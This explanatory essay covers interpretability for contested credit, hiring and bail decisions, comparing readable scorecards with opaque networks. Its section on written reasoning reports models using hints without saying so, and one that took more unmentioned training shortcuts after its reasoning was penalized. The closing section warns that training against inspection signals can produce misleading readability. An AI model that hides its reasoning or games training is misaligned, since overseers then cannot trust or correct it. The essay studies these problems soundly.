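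Two leading research groups have turned away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behavior and investigating its causes.

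Lindsey attributes the change largely to urgent needs, so it isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible, but it does suggest that banks and courts shouldn't expect a complete, readable account of a large network's decisions any time soon. Investigating why a model did one particular thing is closer to what a person contesting a decision needs. However, Lindsey's examples are serious incidents, such as cyberattacks on real systems, and a company won't investigate every rejected application with the same effort.

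### A model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If an employer uses such a model to screen job applications, the text looks like the statement of reasons that a credit network lacks. It also has an advantage over a letter written afterward, because it can affect the model's answer. But the Dallas example shows that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it down, so the text may be incomplete.

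Researchers can test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by planting a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a note that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the note probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. An employer could run a similar test by adding a candidate's age to an application and, if the recommendation changes, checking whether the explanation mentions age.

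Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good grade in training without properly doing the task. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google found that language about shortcuts in the written reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of the run (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

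Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than 61%. One possible reason is that the model still mentioned many shortcuts but used fewer words to do so.

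Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading process could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. This is one small run, and the shortcuts concerned training tasks, not decisions about people. But an employer could easily make the same mistake. If it penalized a screening model for writing about candidates' pregnancies, the model might stop mentioning pregnancy but keep rejecting pregnant candidates.

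Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence.

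### Using these results to contest a decision

Most of these experiments help engineers choose methods and find faults, and individuals can use them only indirectly. A rejected applicant's lawyer could ask whether the bank's explanation software passes the scrambling test, or whether a second method gives the same main reasons. If the answer to either question were no, that would discredit the bank's letter but wouldn't show that the refusal was wrong. It could still help the applicant, because under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling the bank would owe her a better explanation.

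Interventions on a network's features come closest to providing evidence about a single decision. If suppressing the features for a house move turns a refusal into an approval, and the applicant never moved, she has a strong reason to demand a review. But she can't run this test herself. The bank needs the exact weights of the model that produced the refusal, and a bank that rents its model may never have had them. It also needs a replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues warn can take considerable cost and effort to train. A bank that changes models often, as Nubank does, might have to repeat much of that work each time. The method therefore requires preparation even though it leaves the original network unchanged, and it would make more sense to reserve it for patterns of complaints than to use it on every refusal.

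For most individual disputes, changing the inputs and rerunning the network takes less work and is easier to understand than examining the network's internals. Examining them becomes worthwhile when the suspected reason is something the network inferred, because then there is no single entry to correct.

Written reasoning needs no special tools, and an employer can store it with each decision at little cost. How much it helps a candidate depends on what it contains. If the screening model wrote that a gap in her employment probably meant poor health, she can show this to a reviewer and explain that she spent the year caring for her father. If it wrote only that other candidates had more relevant experience, she can check this against her own record, but she can't conclude that the gap played no part.

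## Comparisons of transparent scoring models with opaque ones

A bank has to test whether its explanations are faithful only because it uses a model that nobody can read. Many decisions about credit, benefits and bail start from a table of named facts, such as income, debts and earlier arrests. A readable model can combine those facts in a way a person can follow from start to finish. If it also predicts as well as a neural network, there is little reason to use the network.

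### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, organizations should build readable models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones.

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten. Even full agreement wouldn't show that the explanation and the model use the same facts. Her example is COMPAS, a secret program for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which correlate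 with race.

This argument works well against methods like LIME, which put a simpler model in place of the real one. It is weaker against counterfactuals, because the bank can run the network on the altered data and see whether the answer changes. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because a reviewer often has to weigh facts from outside the database, and a counterfactual doesn't show how much those facts should count. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, judges could see that the factor was missing.

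Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms that have only three answers.

The advantages of readable models would matter less if these models were much less accurate, since a worse model also leads lenders to refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin calls it a myth that readability must come at the expense of accuracy. She writes that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on tables with meaningful features, and that people who can read a model also find mistakes in their data. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while interpreting the results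 and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

Mikhail Parakhin, then chief technology officer of the Russian internet company Yandex, took the opposite view in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Artificial Intelligence Has Some Explaining to Do*. He said that explanation "is going to cost you in the quality of the model", because only a restricted set of models is fully explainable. But he agreed with Rudin about the explanations that software vendors sell, and thought many of them gave customers only "fake psychological peace of mind".

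He is right that the best model in a restricted set can't beat the best of all possible models. But that doesn't show how large the loss is, and with limited data a restriction can even help, because a more flexible model may fit chance patterns in the data.

### A scorecard for the loan

A scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up. The fictional one below uses the loan applicant's income of 32,000 euros, her debts of 9,000 and her two late payments.

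| Fact | Points available | Her points | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income in euros | Under 15,000: 0; 15,000 to 29,999: 4; 30,000 to 44,999: 8; 45,000 or more: 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Debts in euros | 15,000 or more: 0; 8,000 to 14,999: 2; 4,000 to 7,999: 6; under 4,000: 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Late payments | Two or more: 0; one: 2; none: 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 10 | 15 |

The total divided by ten is the score used in the same formula as before, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Her 10 points mean a 73% chance of repaying. The bank's threshold of 80% corresponds to 14 points, so she is four points short.

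With debts below 8,000 euros she would have had 14 points, and with no late payments 15. The highest income bracket would have given her only 13. So either lower debts or no late payments would have changed the decision, but a higher income alone would not. The bank's letter gave her late payments as the reason. That explanation was false for the two-unit network. It would be true here, though the letter ought to mention her debts as well.

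If the applicant paid off 3,000 euros of debt last spring, she can correct the debt line herself, from 2 points to 6, and show that she qualifies without anyone rerunning the software. The scorecard also helps a reviewer weigh evidence that isn't on file. If she brings a signed contract for a job that pays 46,000 euros, it would be worth at most three more points, judging by the income line, and she would still need some other change to qualify.

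Software can now choose both the facts a scorecard uses and the points it assigns to them. Rudin shows a scorecard, produced by a program called RiskSLIM, that predicts the risk of arrest within three years of release. It has five lines, three about earlier arrests and two about age. A man released at 22 with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, has 2 points and a predicted risk of 73.1%. If he were released at 41 with the same record, he would have 0 points and a predicted risk of 26.9%.

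### Rule lists and additive models

In a rule list, only the first rule that fits the person counts. Rudin gives this one for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
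4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 19-year-old man with no record can see that his age and sex alone produced the prediction, and his lawyer can attack exactly that.

The list comes from a program called CORELS, which looks for the list that minimizes

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a rule is added only if it removes at least one error per hundred cases. CORELS uses theorems to eliminate most of the possible lists, because trying them all would take far too long. It found the best list for this data in under a minute.

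Scorecards and rule lists both have sharp edges. On the loan scorecard, someone who owes 7,999 euros gets four more points than someone who owes 8,000. Generalized additive models avoid this by using a learned curve for each feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at the applicant's value. The last sum is optional and covers a few pairs of features that matter in combination. People can view each pair's term as a colored grid. A scorecard is the special case in which every curve is a step function.

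The most widely tested additive model is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, from Microsoft Research. It is based on boosted trees, an opaque method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In an EBM, each tree may use only one feature or one pair of features, so all the trees that use only income, for example, add up to a single curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the contributions to a prediction are therefore exact, whereas LIME can only approximate them.

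The curves would also expose the fault that hurt the second loan applicant, whose raise lowered his score. In the two-unit network, a higher income lowers the score only for people whose debts exceed their income. A model with one curve per feature can't contain such a rule, because it applies the same income curve to everyone. A model with an income-and-debts pair could contain it, but anyone who looked at the grid would see a patch where higher incomes lower the score.

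Additive models can't represent rules that involve many features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that they lose accuracy on data where such rules dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Most comparisons use a measure called AUC. For loans, it is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen customer who defaults than to a randomly chosen one who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

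In Rudin's main example, which is about bail, the list of three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error on records from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it isn't a neural network, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its maker published it. The comparison shows that 130 secret factors gave no advantage over age, sex and prior offenses. She also cites studies, more relevant to neural networks, in which standard machine learning methods predicted rearrest only about as accurately as readable ones.

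*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reviews comparisons of credit models going back to 2003. Boosted trees often ranked first, ahead of most neural networks. Logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum through the same probability formula as the scorecard, remained the industry's benchmark. Several studies found that newer readable models sacrificed little accuracy.

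Recent results vary more than Rudin or Parakhin would suggest. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) uses a US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) averages results over 40 datasets. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an additive model with an opaque one. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on loans. The last row of the table below comes from six large datasets in which they set the default rate at 15%.

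| Data | Readable model | Opaque model | Lead of the opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health survey, 442,067 people | EBM: 0.8430 | TabICL, a neural network: 0.8440 | 0.0010 |
| 40 mixed datasets | EBM: 0.9188 | LightGBM, boosted trees: 0.9174 | −0.0014 |
| Additive model against an opaque one | Additive model: 0.900 | Opaque model: 0.917 | 0.017 |
| Six loan datasets | Logistic regression: 0.716 | TabPFN-3, a neural network: 0.783 | 0.067 |

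The EBM's small lead in the second row comes from 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply that it performed about as well as boosted trees. The large gap in the last row is partly due to the choice of readable model, since logistic regression can't fit curved relationships. The gap also shows why accuracy matters to applicants. Out of 1,000 pairs of one customer who defaults and one who repays, TabPFN-3 would rank about 67 more pairs correctly than logistic regression.

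Baesens and colleagues also found a case in which a restriction helped. When they removed defaulting customers until only 0.25% of those remaining had defaulted, logistic regression scored 0.689 and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, scored 0.683. TabPFN-3 scored higher than both, at 0.718.

A bank can't choose a readable model on reputation alone. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a customer defaults, no ranking of the methods held from one dataset to the next. Models designed to be very compact took much longer to train.

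### Neural networks for tables

Until recently, Rudin's side could point out that neural networks weren't even the best opaque models for tables. That has changed with TabPFN and similar networks, which their developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. The bank gives the trained network a table of past customers and their outcomes, along with the new applicant's data, and the network estimates her risk without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million weights that accepts up to a million rows.

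The effect shows in TabArena, a public ranking of methods on 51 datasets, several of them about credit. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the ranking, the EBM had 1,292 points and the best method had 1,569, which implies that the best method would beat the EBM 83% of the time. By October 2026, according to a table in *TabAbax* (2026), the EBM had 1,254 points and the leader, a neural model called Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957, which implies that the leader would win 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the competitors had changed, but the EBM's rating fell only 38 points while the neural models moved further ahead.

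Elo ratings count wins regardless of margin. By another measure on the same leaderboard, switching from the EBM to the best method for each dataset would cut its error by about 21% on average. Percentage reductions can make small improvements look large when the error is already low. For example, raising the AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 cuts the error by a third.

On loans, the new networks' lead over boosted trees is small. Across 14 datasets, Baesens and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on every dataset, but it also underestimated the default rate on every one, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A bank with a fixed threshold would have to correct for that. The 33 methods compared did not include an additive model, so the study does not show how much accuracy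 a lender would lose by choosing a good one.

Lending conditions also change over time, and TabArena leaves out data with such changes. On tables where the test cases come later than the training cases, Prior Labs found that conventional neural networks tuned for the task still did best, partly because those tables tend to be very large. Those networks are opaque too, so this result doesn't favor readable models.

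TabPFN also makes a refusal harder to contest because its result depends on the other customers in the table as well as on the applicant's own data. The bank can repeat the decision only if it has kept that exact table, and a full explanation would have to cover how other people's histories affected the applicant's result.

Training in advance may also benefit readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that takes in a table and produces the curves of an additive model. The network is opaque, but an applicant needs only the curves to follow her score.

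The performance gap between opaque and readable models has widened on general benchmarks, which affects what a law could demand. Rudin suggested banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A lender could now escape such a ban by showing that its opaque model performs better by a few thousandths. Her weaker proposal, which holds up better, would require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are, so that a regulator could judge whether the gain justifies a decision that nobody can follow.

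### Problems that a readable model still has

The health survey shows that bad data can matter more than the choice of model. Two of its 39 features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, were often consequences of the illness the models were supposed to detect. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed them, the AUC of all ten models fell by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and the worst. A doctor who reads an EBM can see that it relies on the scan, but someone still has to recognize that relying on it is a mistake.

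In the same study, using one cutoff for everyone, the EBM caught 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. Boosted trees had nearly the same gap. Removing sex from the EBM's inputs still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other features partly stand in for sex. Editing the curves and giving men and women different constants reduced it to about one point. Separate cutoffs for men and women did equally well, and they work with any model. With either the edits or the separate cutoffs, however, the share of flagged people who had actually had a heart attack differed more between men and women than before.

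When features are correlated, equally accurate scorecards can give different reasons for the same decision. Customers with large debts, for example, also tend to pay late. One bank's scorecard might take seven points from a loan applicant for debts and five for late payments, while another bank's equally accurate scorecard takes three and nine. Both banks would describe their own arithmetic faithfully, but the first would give her debts as the main reason and the second her late payments. For some customers, the decisions would differ as well, which is called predictive multiplicity.

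A readable model can also be too long. Rudin cites research finding that people can handle seven things at once, give or take two. The EBM in the main health comparison had 37 features, plus pairs of features. A patient could still check the few lines that most affected her result, but few people could keep the whole model in mind while looking for a hidden proxy. Shorter models are easier to check but often less accurate. In the comparison on 40 datasets, two compact rule-based models scored 0.9105 and 0.9048, against the EBM's 0.9188. Part of Parakhin's trade-off therefore still applies when a bank chooses among readable models.

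A clear rule can still be unjust. Rudin mentions a 1928 scorecard for predicting parole violations that raised a person's risk score if they were a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well".

### Images, speech and free text

The argument for readable models depends on each feature meaning something by itself. A photograph is also a table of numbers, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing alone, and moving the camera slightly changes almost every number without changing what the picture shows. A curve for each pixel would therefore be useless. The same is true of the individual measurements in a sound recording. In free text, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so "late" counts in a customer's favor in "never late" but against her in "always late".

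Parakhin's claim is most convincing for data of this kind, where even Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains. She still thinks developers can build some readability into them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, cites several image networks that became much more interpretable without losing accuracy. But making language models readable can cause much larger losses in accuracy.

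One compromise is to have a network turn the raw data into named facts and a second model decide from those. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London did this for 50 eye diseases. One algorithm marked the areas of a scan that seemed to show disease, and another used the marks to make a diagnosis, so doctors could compare the marks with the scan. Neil Rabinowitz, a DeepMind researcher, said that this works when people know enough about the reasoning behind a decision to train a model on it, but Bloomberg Businessweek notes that they often don't.

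A bank could likewise use a neural network to identify named facts in payment histories and a scorecard to score them. If the network flagged a customer's income as irregular, the scorecard would deduct points, and she could contest the finding with her payslips. But Nubank's network improved on hand-made measures by finding signals that had no names, so a bank that allowed only named facts might lose some of that gain.

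## Neural networks trained so that their workings can be read

Developers can also combine the two steps, reading raw data and deciding from named facts, in a single network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced a design of this kind, the concept bottleneck model, in 2020. More recently, OpenAI and the company Guide Labs have tried to make language models readable by changing how they train them. Their results give some idea of how much of a large network's computation a person could follow, and with what drawbacks.

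### Concept bottlenecks

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the original design. One part of the network turns the input x into scores c for concepts that people have named. Another part predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

Training needs examples labeled with both the right answer and the concepts present. It reduces two measures of error, called losses. One compares the concept scores with the concept labels, and the other compares the final answer with the right one. In the original version, the answer is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

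Suppose a bank trains such a model on payment histories, and it produces these fictional numbers for the loan applicant:

| Concept | Her concept score | Weight | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.90 |
| Recent house move | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Regular saving | 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.80 |
| Constant | | | +1.50 |
| Total | | | 1.00 |

The applicant's total of 1.00 is below the 1.39 needed to meet the bank's threshold. But she hasn't moved house. She paid a removal company for her mother, and the network wrongly counted the payment as evidence of a move. A reviewer can correct this by setting the score for a house move to zero, which raises her total to 1.40 and gets her the loan. In an ordinary network, someone would first have to find the features that represent a house move.

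The correction works only if the concept's name accurately describes what its score represents. The loss for the final answer rewards anything that improves the prediction, and a score between 0 and 1 can carry extra information. Researchers call this leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing the score would still change the output by the stated amount, but the label describes only part of what the score represents.

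In the bank's model, leakage might mean that women get 0.9 for irregular income while men with equally irregular incomes get 0.7, so the women lose an extra 0.2 points. A woman whose income really is irregular would be told something true and have no reason to suspect anything. Somebody would have to compare the scores of many similar men and women to find the difference.

Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the two parts separately. They trained the second part on the true concept labels instead of the first part's scores, so the loss for the final answer couldn't push extra information into the scores. The drawback is that the second part is never trained on the imperfect scores it will receive in use.

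### Removing most of the connections

Gao and colleagues limit the network's connections, which gives it less opportunity to spread one idea over many units, and don't choose any concepts in advance. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a fully connected network and gradually tightened the limit. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit in such a model has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

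To test whether this made the models easier to follow, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines what can come after its name.

For each task, the software then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. It deleted a unit by freezing its activation at the unit's average, so that the unit no longer responded to the input. It kept deleting units as long as the loss on the task stayed at or below 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code equally well overall.

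The researchers also ran the opposite test. When they deleted only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

### Quotation marks and brackets

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, which are units or the channels that carry numbers between them, and nine connections. It works like this:

1. In the earliest layer, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
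2. In a later layer, an attention head (one part of an attention layer) uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark. It ignores the words in between.
3. The head copies the second unit's signal to the end of the string. A positive number makes the model write a double mark, and a negative number makes it write a single one.

This is the whole procedure, and a programmer could have written it. But the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the wider training data.

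The circuit for brackets is more revealing because it has a flaw. A simple list in Python ends with one closing bracket, while a list inside another list ends with two. The model detects every opening bracket, averages that signal over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Ten tokens with two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, so the model writes two closing brackets. Ten tokens with one opening bracket give 0.1, so it writes one. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, its two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, and the model can be expected to mistake it for a simple list.

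Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, not just the circuit, and the model failed on long lists as expected. They could also cause the opposite error by putting stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that sparse training did not cause it.

For someone who wants to challenge a system, the rule is more useful than an explanation of one answer. The researchers used it to work out which other inputs the model would get wrong. A credit network that judged overdrafts by their share of all transactions would have a similar fault, since it would overlook overdrafts in busy accounts. A regulator who could read that rule could find the fault before anyone complained.

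### How far sparse training goes

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about one researcher-day examining each. They could only partly explain the circuit for variables. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and related components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without data made for the task, and a bank trying to explain a refusal would not have such a well-defined task to start from.

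Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a dense network cost 10,000 euros to train, a comparable sparse one could cost 1 to 10 million euros at the same price per calculation. Computers process large, regular blocks of numbers efficiently, but they are much less efficient with scattered nonzero weights.

Making a network of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but less capable. Making the network bigger without adding nonzero weights improves both readability and capability. But the team has struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nubank's larger credit network has far more weights than that, so the method isn't yet ready even for that network.

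OpenAI reports that large parts of the computation remain uninterpreted even in the models it has trained. In July 2026, researchers followed up by testing whether single weights have a clear use across all kinds of text. Their software removed a weight, identified where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short description of those places. A description counted only if it also held for new text. By this standard, between 12% and 31% of the weights in sparse transformers were interpretable, a larger share than in dense transformers. Even these descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

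A sparse model could instead help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. If this worked on larger models, a bank could keep its efficient network, but it would again depend on a second model to explain the first.

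### A language model with named concepts

Guide Labs chose its concepts before training, as in a concept bottleneck, but on a much larger scale. It trained its eight-billion-weight model, Steerling-8B, to fill in hidden words in a text. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one token at a time.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company built one. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, producing about 14 million different tags. Software grouped the tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. Most are topics, but about 80 describe tone and 38 mark references to demographic groups. Another model then applied the labels to the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

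In a small study, people saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept and judged whether they formed a recognizable idea. They judged the words recognizable as an idea in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and too muddled in 17%. Other participants rated possible names for the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people averaged 3.50, but this comparison covered only 34 concepts.

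The labels on individual passages were rougher than the names. An automatic judge gave the predicted labels an average score of 2.94 out of 5 for relevance to new passages. Labels of that quality may be good enough to teach a model what a concept means across billions of passages, but they are a weaker basis for telling one person that a concept counted against her.

### Adding up the reasons for one word

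Just before Steerling-8B chooses a word, a special layer splits its activations into three parts. Named concepts account for one part. Another comes from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model forms for itself during training and which have no labels to begin with. The residual is whatever remains. The score for an output word y is then

score(y) = Σ kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ × (Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is the pattern of numbers that represents that concept. The letters u and U are the equivalents for unknown concepts, ε is the residual, and W contains the weights for the word y. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts are active at once.

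Suppose an employer uses such a model to screen job applications. To keep the example small, each pattern has only two numbers. The candidate's activations are (1.1, 1.0) and the weights for the word "reject" are (2, 1), so the score for "reject" is 1.1 × 2 + 1.0 × 1 = 3.2. It splits up as follows:

| Part | Activation | Pattern | Contribution to "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: career gap | 0.9 | (1, 0) | 0.9 × 2 = +1.8 |
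| Named concept: team leadership | 0.4 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 |
| Unknown concept 512 | 0.6 | (0.5, 1) | 0.6 × 2 = +1.2 |
| Residual | | (0.1, 0.2) | +0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.2 |

The career gap raised the score for "reject" more than anything else did. The candidate also needs the table for "invite" to know whether the gap changed the decision. If the gap also added 1.8 to the score for "invite", it favored neither answer.

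Named concepts contribute half of the 3.2 points here, or 1.6. Unknown concepts contribute 1.2 and the residual 0.4, so all the concepts together account for 87.5%. Madsen and colleagues measured almost the same share in the real model, 87.6% on average. After they trained it to follow instructions, the share rose to 89.3%, so about 11% of the prediction still bypassed every concept. The share that bypasses *named* concepts must be larger, but this measure doesn't show how much larger, because it counts named and unknown concepts together.

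The exact sum proves less than it appears to, because the residual makes up for whatever the concepts leave out. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) writes the model's main operations as a short program. One line subtracts the concepts from the activations to get the residual, and the next adds them back, so the activations leave the layer unchanged. If someone replaced the pattern for a career gap with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate and the table would still add up to 3.2.

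Guide Labs trained the model to rely on its named concepts. Training randomly switched off parts of the residual so that the model couldn't depend on the residual. In some steps, the model's own concept activations were also replaced with the correct labels. Both measures push the model to put useful information into the named concepts, but neither ensures that all of it goes there.

Guide Labs also tried removing the residual, which would force every prediction through the concepts. This did lasting damage to a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short text, was about 31% instead of 36%, when guessing gives 25%, so the company kept the residual. Storing the unknown concepts more compactly, which takes about 15 times less memory in the full model, reduced the share explained by concepts from roughly 90% to 80% in the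 small model.

### What readability cost in accuracy

The best evidence on how the concept layer affects training comes from pairs of smaller models, one with the layer and one without. Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of language models that predict the next word and pairs that fill in hidden words. They varied the models' size and amount of training, and measured how fast the loss fell as computation increased.

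It fell at least as fast in the models with concepts. The team concludes that readability adds a small penalty that stays fixed as model size increases. Part of the faster improvement is due to the setup. Every model had the same long list of concepts, so the concept layer made up about 89% of all the weights in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smaller models at a greater disadvantage.

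The paper describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the largest budget it lists for the models with concepts is only about 31 times the smallest. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times that largest budget. Based on the smaller models, its predicted loss was 2.61, and its actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, though there was no version of Steerling-8B without concepts to compare it with.

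The company instead compared it with open models of similar size, which had used two to 16 times more computation. The table gives average scores in percent. The two columns use different sets of tests, and the second is for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Version that follows instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
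| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 10% lower. Among the versions that follow instructions, which are the kind an employer would use, the others average 45.4 and Steerling-8B scores 26% lower. Less computation probably explains some of the gap, and the training data, which contained little mathematics and code at first, may explain some too. These comparisons can't separate those causes from the effect of the concepts.

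Still, Guide Labs restricts far less of the model than sparse training does. It restricts one layer near the end and leaves the other layers much as they would be in an ordinary model. The method therefore takes little extra computation, but it also explains less. The table for the job candidate shows that a career gap counted against her, but not how the model decided that she had one. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

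### Do the labels match what drives the output?

Training a model to look readable could make it misleading. A short forum post about Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, called the method an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce the right signal without the behavior that signal is supposed to indicate, much as Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often but not take fewer of them. The post warned that the model Steerling-8B might activate sensible-looking concepts that have no effect on its decisions.

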